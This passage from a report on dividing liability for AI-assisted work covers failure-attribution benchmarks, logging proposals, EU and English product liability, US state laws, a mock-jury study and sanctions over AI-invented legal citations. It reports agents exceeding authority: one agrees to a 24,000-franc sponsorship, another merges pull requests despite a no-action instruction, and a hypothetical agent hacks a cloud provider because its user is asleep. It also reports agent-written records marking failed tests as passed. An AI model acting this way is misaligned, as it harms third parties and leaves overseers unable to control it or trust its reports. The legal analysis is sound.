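The 91 per cent is probably too optimistic for ordinary failures. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes how researchers made the examples in Who&When Pro by replaying a run up to some point and inserting one error. They therefore knew the right answer for certain, but a planted error may be easier to spot than one an agent made itself. Jin and colleagues had also trained their network on other examples from the same collection.

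A method can also score highly by guessing well. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. Most of the failures were agents giving up, and the labels placed the error at that moment, which was usually the last step. On three sets of runs, always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 66 contained an action that had put the customer's goal out of reach, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule did about as well as chance. This objection doesn't apply to the 52 per cent score on Who&When, where the best such rule scores only 16 per cent.

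A tool that identifies the wrong agent in three cases out of ten can help an engineer decide where to look first. Jin and colleagues' method is more useful for this than its accuracy suggests, because on one part of TraceElephant it ranked the right step among its top five 78 per cent of the time. But it would be much too unreliable as the main evidence that one company should pay.

### One culprit or several?

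A more basic difficulty for a court is that these tests require naming a single culprit. Naagarajan and Streif cite a collection of 143 logs, 81 per cent of which contained more than one error, with an average of four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes the assumption that each failure has a single right answer, and reports that language models do well when scoring allows for several perspectives.

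Which agent is blamed can depend on a convention. Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest decisive error, so in the consulting example they would name the drafting agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues built TraceElephant from 220 failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), and they would name the checking agent. They reason that a failure isn't inevitable while somebody whose job is to catch the mistake can still catch it. Both conventions are reasonable for engineers who want to know what to fix. But the drafting company could prefer a tool trained on Chen and colleagues' labels and the checking company one trained on Zhang and colleagues', and each would get a report naming the other's agent. Joint and several liability avoids this choice, since both companies can be liable to the client.

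Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to drawing conclusions from a log alone, because a reader can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They would restore the system to a saved point, change only the suspected cause and let it run again. For the consulting report, this would mean correcting the figure just after the drafting agent wrote it and checking whether the client then received a correct report. When Chen and colleagues added such re-runs, accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

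Restoring a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simple test program at 24 points and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in one setting and 20 in another. An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed these differences. The saved copy had left out the program's place in a sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 points matched. Exact replay may also be impossible when the language model runs on another company's computers. An investigator can then at best run each version many times and compare how often it fails.

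### What a usable record contains

Many systems keep what each agent produced but not what it was given, which makes errors harder to trace. With complete records, the best log-reading method Chen and colleagues tested identified the right agent 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these rates fell to 54 and 17 per cent. If the checking agent wrote "figure matches source", for example, investigators need to know which source it was given before blaming it.

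To let people divide responsibility as well as repair the software, a record should show who acted, on whose instruction and on which version, and who decided.

*Who acted* should identify the particular agent and the company that ran it. An employee's account name isn't enough when agents share the account, as they did at Bashi AI.

The *instruction* shows whether an agent did what somebody asked. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman had authorised it to approach the organisers but not to agree to a sponsorship, and a full log would show where it exceeded that authority. Yao proposes using such logs as the main evidence for dividing liability between users and developers, and making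 it part of a developer's duty of care to keep them. But the record needs to include more than instructions. Manji reports that an agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests after being told to do research and take no action. The company discovered this only through a routine query.

The *version* matters because work can change after somebody approves it. In October 2026, one of Manji's agents merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. Six of the approvals referred to an earlier version, because each merge had changed the next pull request in the chain. This did no harm, because an engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main version of the product. However, the six approvals still look valid in the history. The record should also include the versions of the model and the check. Bashi AI's required test kept the same name when the company reorganised what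 it ran, so "passed" referred to a slightly different procedure afterwards.

Records of *who decided* are the rarest. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, reserving approval for accounts that no agent can use, and stating what an approval means. It might mean that a person read every line or, as with one engineer at Bashi AI, only that they checked an agent's findings. A company could reasonably accept either standard, but a client or an auditor should be able to find out which one it used.

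### Logging each handoff

A company can arrange all this for its own agents, but the consulting report passed through three companies, and longer chains may include companies that no human chose. In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan describes coordinating agents that split up a task and pick other companies' agents to do the parts. The company that deployed the coordinator may not know which agents did the work. If the result harms somebody, a court has no basis for dividing the fault.

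Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also have a verifiable identity linking it to its developer, because even a perfect log of an anonymous agent's actions wouldn't identify anyone to hold liable. Legislators would then set a rule for dividing liability among the developers. Some of the technology already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published a common format for recording agents' actions, and the US standards agency NIST is working on agent identity. Srinivasan thinks a legal duty to use these tools is what's missing.

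The proposal seems right about handoffs, where companies are most likely to blame each other. But a log should name the deployer as well as the developer. If the drafting company had used a free agent such as OpenClaw, the developer's name would do little to identify who chose it, configured it and sold its work.

Cost is the most obvious objection. Reading logs has become cheap, and Su and colleagues' small model went through all the Who&When failures for 16 cents. Keeping logs is a bigger burden, because a useful log includes every document each agent saw, and disputes can begin years later. In England a client usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, but the coding tool Manji used deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. Full logs may not be worthwhile for every task. A firm could keep them for work on which a client will rely heavily, and record only the handoffs for the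 rest.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The logs of the consulting report would contain the client's accounts and the suppliers' prompts, which their owners may regard as trade secrets. Manji withheld Bashi AI's transcripts from publication for similar reasons. Instead of sharing its full log, each company could keep it private and give the others a cryptographic fingerprint of every handoff, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the entry. The companies would then have to open their logs only in a dispute, and perhaps only to a neutral expert. The fingerprints would reveal later tampering, but not an entry that was false from the start.

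Records written by agents can be false. On 1 October, a script that Manji's agents ran recorded four changes as having passed the required test, when three had failed it and the fourth hadn't started it. The script had read the wrong status, and the company's change log, which agents helped to write, repeated the mistake. The error wasn't deliberate, but an agent that misunderstands its work will probably misdescribe it too. Manji therefore doesn't count a decision record as independent evidence if the agent could have written it. It is safer for the software that carries messages between agents to log them, and for people to record their own decisions through a channel that agents can't use.

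A company might also prefer not to keep records that a client could use against it. Courts could remove much of that incentive by making a company that kept no log prove that its agent wasn't at fault, much as the court in *Summers v. Tice* put the burden of proof on the hunters. This rule would be harsh on a small supplier that never knew its agent had joined a chain, so applying it first to the company that put the chain together would be fairer.

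## Who must compensate people harmed by the work

A person injured by AI-assisted work often has no contract with the companies behind it and has never seen their logs. Suppose a company sells home heating controllers, and its coding agents write, approve and release an update that nobody at the company reads. The update removes the limit on the water temperature. The water scalds a tenant, whose treatment and lost wages come to 60,000 euros.

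In some places the tenant has to prove that somebody was careless, for example by arguing that a reasonable company would have had an engineer read the update. Elsewhere the tenant only has to show that the controller was unsafe. The European Union is about to apply this more generous rule to commercial software in general, and England is considering it. No American state has adopted it for AI systems.

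### Europe's rule for unsafe software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. A 1985 directive already did this but left unclear whether software was a product. The new one defines software as a product. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, confirm that this includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet.

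A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. This test doesn't depend on how the maker approved the product, so the tenant's claim is equally good whether an engineer read the update line by line, a second agent approved it, or nobody looked. A company can't escape this kind of liability by pointing to a careful reviewer, and the tenant doesn't need to show that there should have been one.

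The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the new directive nor the old one. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. An older controller can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it. Unless product-safety law sets another test, an update does so if it changes what the product does in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new danger or increases an existing one.

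Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and the tenant would sue under that national law. If a country misses the deadline, the tenant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### Collecting the whole sum from one company

The tenant can claim from the controller's manufacturer, and a company that only puts its own brand on the controller counts as one. If a faulty component made the controller dangerous, the component's maker is usually liable too. A component can be software, such as an AI model. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If the manufacturer has neither, the tenant can claim from the company that stores and ships the controller.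 A shop is liable only if nobody can identify any of these companies in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked by the tenant.

Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The tenant can therefore collect all 60,000 euros from the manufacturer of either the controller or the component, and the one that pays can seek contribution from the other under national law. Neither company can limit by contract what it owes the tenant, and governments can't cap the amount. The "as is" disclaimers that come with most software therefore have no effect on this claim.

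Someone else's part in the accident doesn't reduce the tenant's claim. If a hacker had used a security flaw in the controller to overheat the water, the manufacturer would still owe the full sum. The tenant's own carelessness can reduce the amount owed, for instance if the tenant ignored an update that would have fixed the problem.

A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek contribution from that company. This protects the small company when the tenant sues the manufacturer. But the tenant can also sue the small company directly, and if the manufacturer is bankrupt, the small company could end up paying the whole 60,000 euros.

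### Proving that the controller was defective

The tenant still has to prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the burns. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The European Union's recitals give the example of a product without legally required logging. This is a step towards making companies that keep no logs prove they weren't at fault, but it applies only where another law already requires the logs.

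A court also presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Scalding water from a bathroom tap would probably qualify, and because burns are the typical result of such a defect, the court would also presume that the defect caused them. The tenant might therefore never need to find out which agent wrote the faulty line.

Suppose instead that the controller had kept the water slightly too warm for months and the tenant's skin condition had slowly worsened. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant only has to show that the controller was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. According to the recitals, a person suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

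A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile this rule with the defence, and governments may remove the defence for particular kinds of product. The defence would be of little use to the heating company, since engineers have known for years that coding agents make mistakes.

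If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, a court considers any failure to do so when deciding whether the product is defective. A court might apply the same reasoning to a checking agent that a company sells for catching dangerous errors, though one miss in many thousands might not make the agent defective.

### Harm that the directive doesn't cover

The client that lost 100,000 euros because of a wrong figure gets nothing from the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and the client is a company. A private investor who relied on the same figure would do no better, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

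- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, except data that people use for work

Lost wages count if they result from one of these, as the tenant's do, but a purely financial loss does not. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves either.

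The directive doesn't make an organisation liable for only using someone else's AI system. If a hospital buys a diagnostic agent and relies on it carelessly, a patient can sue the agent's manufacturer under the directive but needs some other law to sue the hospital. A hospital that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a purchased agent for a riskier job might also count as one, because anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it to use takes on the manufacturer's liability.

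The exclusion of information matters most for written work. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The new recitals follow this view and exclude the content of digital files such as e-books.

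This could defeat the claim of the visitor who was hurt when a floor collapsed because a consulting report had misstated the load it could carry. The report is information. The visitor could argue that the drafting agent was the defective product, but the agent did harm only because people believed what it wrote, and the directive doesn't clearly cover that. The directive does treat a file that controls a machine as a product, so the visitor would have a good claim if the agent had designed the floor's brackets and a 3D printer had made them directly from its file. Taking people out of the process can therefore improve the victim's position.

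Free software supplied outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

### England: negligence, with some exceptions

English law has no equivalent rule for software sold on its own. As the Law Gazette reported, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act doesn't cover it. The tenant might still have a claim under the Act because the controller is a physical object, but someone injured by a standalone program usually has to prove negligence.

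The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how negligence applies to AI. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

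The statement's main answer to the lack of vicarious liability for AI systems is the *non-delegable duty*, a duty to protect someone that an organisation still owes after handing the work to others. For example, employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe patients safe treatment. Mishcon de Reya explains that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from an AI system even if it used the system carefully. The law firm Mills & Reeve repeats the taskforce's example of an NHS Trust, which couldn't escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. The Trust could claim a contribution from the developer.

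This gives outsiders nearly what a final arbiter would, because the patient knows whom to ask for compensation without first finding out who decided what. But only certain relationships create these duties. The visitor under the collapsed floor probably has no such relationship with the consulting firm or its suppliers, and so would have to show that one of them was careless.

Who is careless will depend on the facts, but the law firms that have summarised the statement see some patterns. Pinsent Masons reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. Legal IT Insider reports, however, that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. A&O Shearman expects negligence claims to fall more often on the companies that build applications on those models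 or use them. It calls application developers a "squeezed middle" because they may accept liability to their customers that they can't pass back to the model's developer.

The statement also deals with a causation problem like that of the five reviewers whose report needed only three votes. If each reviewer worked for a different company, no single company's approval would have made the difference, but a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's did. In some cases English courts ask instead whether each party *materially contributed* to the damage, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do so for AI. Mishcon de Reya summarises the principle as applying when several parties each breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Applying it to AI would stop companies from escaping liability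 by adding more approvers.

Victims of AI-related harm can also be partly to blame. Mishcon de Reya cites the taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI system's driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer route exists. A court would probably reduce that person's damages.

### When reading the output creates liability

Under English defamation law, reviewing an AI system's work can make a company more likely to be liable. Suppose a website's AI agent writes profiles of business people and falsely accuses one of fraud. The victim can sue whoever published the accusation, which in the taskforce's view means anyone who participated in its publication or authorised it. The taskforce considers a company more likely to count as a publisher if somebody manually reviews the AI system's output before it appears.

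The website would gain little by dismissing its editors, because a company is also more likely to count as a publisher if it deliberately uses an AI system to publish statements to the public as part of its business. The rule might still discourage review by a company further back in the chain, such as a supplier that could inspect a sample of the profiles but doesn't publish them itself. The taskforce stresses that each case will depend heavily on its facts.

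### A proposal to follow Europe

English law may move closer to the EU's. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes that software and AI systems should count as products however a company delivers them. The proposals would also extend liability to online marketplaces and to companies that store and ship products, and would let people claim compensation for destroyed data. A court could presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult, but the defendant could rebut the presumption.

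The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on it. So for some years, a person injured by standalone software could find it much easier to claim compensation in Dublin than in London.

### California removes an excuse, Colorado divides the fault

The United States has no national rule, and states have begun with different parts of the problem. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that someone else was at fault.

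AB 316 therefore doesn't settle who pays. If the tenant sued the heating company in California, the company couldn't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that the component's supplier was 80 per cent to blame. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as lost wages and medical bills, so if the heating company bore any of the fault, the tenant could still collect those losses from it in full. For pain and suffering, the company would generally owe only its own share.

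Colorado's law of May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses the division of fault for discrimination but not for physical injury. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer of an automated system by how much each was to blame. The rule applies when somebody sues under the state's anti-discrimination law over an important decision that the system materially influenced. For example, if a screening tool rejected a job applicant because of a disability, a court might assign 70 per cent of the fault to the tool's developer for biased software and 30 per cent to the employer for ignoring complaints about it.

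Colorado's approach has the advantage that each company pays for its own failings, but somebody has to establish what those failings were. That is hard when the developer's training data and the employer's settings both influenced the decision. A rule that divides fault also doesn't settle what happens when the developer can't pay its 70 per cent.

### When every company was careful

Fault-based rules help victims least when nobody was at fault. IMDA's group of lawyers in Singapore explored this with a hypothetical case in their May 2026 paper. Alice uses an AI agent that can operate a computer, and she has told it to ask before doing anything sensitive. She asks it to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored by a cloud company, but the service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the company's servers. The attack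 causes further downtime and exposes other customers' data, which criminals use for identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that the hack needs Alice's approval, but also that she is asleep and the class might soon be full.

The cloud company and its customers would have trouble proving negligence. The assistant's supplier may not have had a close enough relationship with them to owe them a duty of care. Alice gave a sensible instruction, and the developer and the supplier may both have tested the agent and added reasonable safeguards. The harm may also have been too hard to foresee, since few people would expect booking a class to lead to a break-in.

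Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the *type* of harm, not exactly how it came about. If a trading agent steals from people's accounts, its deployer may not have foreseen theft but could have foreseen financial loss. Some of the lawyers argued that because everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, any unexpected behaviour is foreseeable. That argument seems too broad, because foreseeability would then no longer limit anyone's liability for an agent.

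The group also considered strict liability. The model's developer, the assistant's supplier and any company deploying it could share liability from the start, so that victims could claim from any of them. The companies would divide the cost among themselves, perhaps according to how much control each had. Because they could take a long time to settle this, the law might instead name one company to pay first and let it recover money from the others. This would suit victims best, since they would know whom to claim from, but the group thought deciding which company should pay first would be complex.

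Some of the lawyers worried that strict liability would have no clear limit, because an agent's mistakes can spread in ways that the harm from a faulty kettle can't. They also objected that it would treat a company with excellent safeguards like one with none, and that users might take less care. Others replied that a company which deploys an agent it knows to be unpredictable shouldn't avoid paying just because it was careful. Possible compromises include a cap on compensation, or strict liability only for high-risk uses or for harm to consumers. IMDA's paper makes no recommendation.

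### Where people put an AI system's share of the blame

Where compensation depends on fault, it matters how the people deciding a case think about AI. In Nguyen and colleagues' mock-jury study, 69 (36 per cent) of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases blamed the AI system at least once before learning that it can't legally be at fault.

Participants blamed the AI system more often when its deployer had also contributed to the harm. The AI system received some fault in 37 per cent of answers about deleted business files and 40 per cent of those about a leaked manuscript. The figures were 16 per cent for a fake kidnapping and 10 per cent for a harmful weight-loss plan, both of which the researchers had written so that the deployer was blameless. Believing that everyday AI systems can plan or feel pain was at most weakly related to blaming them. Some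 participants may have blamed whatever was closest to the damage. One gave the AI system 65 per cent of the blame for deleting files without asking, and gave its deployer no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

The researchers use the term *blame leakage* for cases where part of the AI system's share of the fault later goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measured it in two ways, and illustrate both with three participants who initially divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically, assigning 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system.

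The *absolute* measure assumes that the deployer should take over all 15 points. One participant did this, raising the deployer's share to 55 per cent. Another raised the victim's share to 12 per cent, the deployer's to 47 and the user's to 41. The deployer gained only 7 of the 15 points, and the other 8 went to the victim and the user.

The *proportional* measure allows for people who scale up the remaining shares until they add up to 100. The victim, deployer and user had 85 points between them, so dividing each share by 0.85 gives about 12 for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. No points leaked for the participant who chose those numbers. The third participant chose 25, 30 and 45, which gave the deployer less blame than before the AI system was removed. About 17 points leaked in that case, even after allowing for rescaling.

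The absolute measure found leakage in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI system, and the proportional measure in 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards victims and users. The higher figure depends on the view that a deployer should answer for its AI system as an employer does for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues mention arguments for that view without fully committing to it. One is that companies can't avoid liability by blaming an employee's independent decisions, so they would have a reason to replace staff with agents if they could avoid it by blaming an agent's.

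### The moral crumple zone

Nguyen and colleagues compare their finding to Elish's *moral crumple zone*, the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

If a reviewer employed by the company carelessly approves a dangerous update, the company is vicariously liable to the victim for the reviewer's negligence. The reviewer may still take the blame inside the company, but the victim loses no money if a jury blames the reviewer. A customer who used the AI system isn't an employee, so the company isn't vicariously liable for the customer's negligence. Blame assigned to the victim is worse still, because it directly reduces the compensation.

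### Should careless deployers and users answer for the whole?

Nguyen and colleagues argue on this basis that deployers and users who handled generative AI carelessly should be jointly and severally liable. Suppose the leak cost the manuscript's author $100,000 and the user has no money. The table shows what the author could collect from the deployer under each of the three participants' final answers.

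| Final shares: victim, deployer, user | Leakage, absolute | Leakage, proportional | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | 0 points | None | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | 8 points | 0 points | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | 25 points | 17 points | $30,000 | $75,000 |

By the absolute measure, blame leaked only to the victim in 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system. The proposal wouldn't help those victims, and it wouldn't help if jurors found the deployer blameless. The researchers designed the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the deployer was not at fault, and 93 of 106 answers assigned it no fault. A victim in such a case could collect only from the user.

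Nguyen and colleagues cite precedents for a narrow exception of this kind. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability for negligence but keep joint and several liability for some pollution cases. Their other precedent, the EU's directive, doesn't cover careless users.

One objection is that jurors might find a rich company slightly at fault just to make it pay. Participants in the experiment rarely changed their findings this way, which is some reassurance, but one raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, the threshold in that version, by supposing that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the description mentioned no such promise. The researchers also didn't say which parties could afford to pay, so the study can't show what jurors would do if they knew that the user was bankrupt and the deployer was not.

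The proposal would be hardest on small firms. Suppose a jury awards $100,000 in damages and finds a ten-person start-up 5 per cent at fault because its writing assistant had an unclear privacy warning. The rest of the fault lies with a user who can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the start-up would owe the full $100,000 instead of $5,000. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could slow innovation by smaller companies, but think that stronger incentives to prevent harm and insure against it would justify that. They quote a supporting argument from a Californian judge, who wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, whereas an injured person may have to bear it alone.

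That argument is more convincing for a large AI company than for the start-up, which may have few customers to share the cost and may struggle to find affordable insurance. Europe's waiver wouldn't help, because it limits only what a small software maker owes to another company. The New Zealand Law Commission's exception for minor defendants seems a better fit, but it applies only if the victim still has an effective remedy. If the user has no money, the author can recover only from the start-up, so the exception wouldn't protect the start-up.

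## Who answers for work that is merely wrong or poor

Most bad work injures nobody. A report with a wrong figure or an invented reference wastes the client's money and time, and the firm loses some trust. Europe's product liability rules don't cover such losses, and courts are cautious about compensating them when the claim isn't based on a contract. Who pays therefore depends mostly on what the parties promised each other and, in some professions, on who signed the work.

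### Up the chain, one contract at a time

The client in the consulting example has a contract only with the firm, so it claims from the firm. It doesn't need to know that two other companies' agents wrote and checked the report. If the firm promised accurate figures, the wrong figure is a breach. Consultants more often promise only reasonable care and skill, and the client then has to argue that a careful firm would have caught the error. That argument is easier to make if nobody at the firm opened the report, though the firm might reply that its checking agent misses fewer errors than a tired partner would.

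The firm can then claim from the drafting company under their own contract. Unlike a claim for contribution, this claim depends on what the drafting company promised, not on its share of the fault. If the drafting company is solvent this time and had promised the firm accurate figures, the firm might recover all 100,000 euros, even if a court would have put only half the fault on the drafting company. The drafting company could object that the real cause was the firm's failure to read the report. If it loses that argument, it can try to recover the money under its own contract with the developer of its AI model.

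The loss can't be passed further up the chain when a contract blocks it. Software companies often supply their products "as is", meaning without promising that they work, and cap what they owe at the fee they received. For example, the drafting company might cap what it owes at the 3,000 euros that the firm paid it, and the firm might cap what it owes at the 20,000-euro price of the report.

| Terms | Client bears | Firm bears | Drafting company bears |
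|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Only the drafting company has a cap | 0 | 97,000 | 3,000 |
| Both companies have caps | 80,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 |

With both caps in place, most of the loss falls on the client, who had no say in which agents the firm used. IMDA's group of lawyers considered contracts an efficient way to allocate risk in advance, but warned that the parties with the least bargaining power may end up accepting most of it. Courts can refuse to enforce some of these terms. In England, for example, a business that excludes liability in its standard terms usually has to show that the exclusion is reasonable. A company dealing with another of similar size will find it harder than a consumer to escape what it agreed.

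A supplier could instead offer a warranty that fits the way it makes its product. Stanford Law School suggests one tied to how well the software performs in simulated use, but knew of nobody offering one in February 2026. Insurers have no category for software that no person has reviewed, and investors would see the warranty as volunteering for liability. That may change as suppliers collect better data. A company that knows its agent gets one figure in 500 wrong could work out how much it would have to pay for those errors and include that in its price.

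### When two companies owe the whole job

In a chain of contracts, each company is responsible only to its own customer. The client would have more protection if the firm and the drafting company jointly promised the report in one contract.

Countries differ on whether each party then owes the whole job. English law presumes that people who make a single promise together are jointly liable, so any one of them may have to pay for the whole failure. German law presumes joint and several liability here too. The French civil code does not, so the parties generally have to agree to it. French courts do presume it, however, between businesses in commercial dealings.

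These presumptions won't help the client if the contract divides the work. If the firm promises the analysis and the drafting company promises the text, each normally owes only its own part. A careful client therefore writes "jointly and severally" into the contract, as clients of large construction projects often do when several companies bid together.

Joint and several liability is easier to defend here than after an accident, because the companies agreed to it and could charge for the risk. It also gives them a reason to check each other's finances before they sign. But a small company may have guaranteed work it could never afford to redo. It can ask its partner for an indemnity, a promise to repay whatever it pays for the partner's mistakes, but this is worthless if the partner goes bankrupt.

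### Two law firms and one unchecked brief

Courts have dealt with careless AI-assisted work most often when lawyers cited cases that don't exist. *Lacey v. State Farm* is especially useful because the errors passed between two firms and everyone involved explained under oath what they had assumed.

Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey in her lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to manage disputes about evidence, asked both sides for briefs on whether he should privately inspect documents that State Farm wanted to withhold. The order and sworn statements filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) show how Lacey's lawyers divided the work.

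| Lawyer | What they did | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Trent Copeland, partner at Ellis George | Prepared an outline using three AI tools, sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning them, and later signed the brief | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
| Keian Vahedy, associate at K&L Gates | Drafted the brief, and checked the cases they had found but not those in the outline | Somebody had already checked the outline |
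| Ryan Keech, partner at K&L Gates | Commented on the draft in general terms | Whoever finalised the brief would check it |

The day before the deadline, Copeland told K&L Gates that Ellis George would take responsibility for finalising and filing the brief. Ellis George therefore had the final say, at least in name. Even so, about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

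Wilner found the argument persuasive enough to look up the cases, couldn't verify two of them, and emailed the lawyers. They sent a new version the same day, and Vahedy thanked Wilner for catching the two errors. The new version left those out but still contained about six other AI errors. Wilner attributed this second filing to K&L Gates in the order, but the lawyers said in their statements that Copeland filed it and Vahedy sent the email. Nobody told Wilner about the AI tools until Wilner demanded a fuller explanation.

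K&L Gates argued that it shouldn't pay anything, because its lawyers had used no AI, didn't know that Copeland had, and hadn't signed or filed the brief. Ellis George replied that Copeland had offered the outline only as an overview and was not the main drafter. Wilner rejected both excuses and called the affair a "collective debacle". Copeland had put the other lawyers at risk by not telling them where the research came from, and K&L Gates hadn't checked it. Sending the second version without mentioning AI was perhaps worst of all.

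Wilner disregarded the briefs, refused Lacey's requests about the documents, and ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100, jointly and severally. Of this, $26,100 reimbursed State Farm for Wilner's work on the matter, and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal fees. Wilner penalised no individual lawyer, because they had all admitted their mistakes and apologised.

The order does not set each firm's share. Making each firm liable for the full amount seems fair, since one email would have revealed that neither was checking the outline. The outcome was harder on Lacey, who lost the dispute over the documents even though Wilner recognised that Lacey was not at fault and made only the firms pay. Lacey would have to claim compensation for that loss from the firms.

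### What other courts charged the people who signed

Other American judges have divided responsibility between lawyers in quite different ways. They usually apply Rule 11 of the federal court rules. Under that rule, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on.

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a Kansas patent case, a lawyer named Sandeep Seth had asked ChatGPT to play a judge and write a ruling in the client's favour, then used the invented authorities in a brief. Four other lawyers signed the brief without checking the citations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken the rule, because a lawyer can't delegate this duty, but it set penalties according to each lawyer's fault. Seth had to pay $5,000 and lost permission to appear in the case. Two senior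 lawyers who had signed without reading the brief, the lead lawyer and one who was on holiday abroad when it was filed, had to pay $3,000 each. The court didn't fine a junior associate, because the associate's superiors had expected only small edits to the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience.

A week earlier, a judge in Pennsylvania had declined to fine a lawyer who signed a brief with bad citations. Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, had told a new law clerk to double-check the citations, and the clerk had used AI. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Judge Kearney (2026) made Anderson pay $4,000 personally and criticised the decision to fire the clerk instead of correcting the brief. Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer, had signed and filed the brief without reading the cases. He had accepted responsibility and taken a course on AI, and only had to send the ruling to a lawyers'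 association as a lesson to others.

The winery dispute *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was more expensive. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that three briefs over five months contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court made the local lawyer pay 15 per cent of the other side's costs for that stage of the case and the lead lawyer pay the rest.

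The table adds two 2025 cases that the Kansas and Pennsylvania judges summarised.

| Case | Lawyer who wrote or supervised the faulty work | Other lawyers |
|---|---|---|
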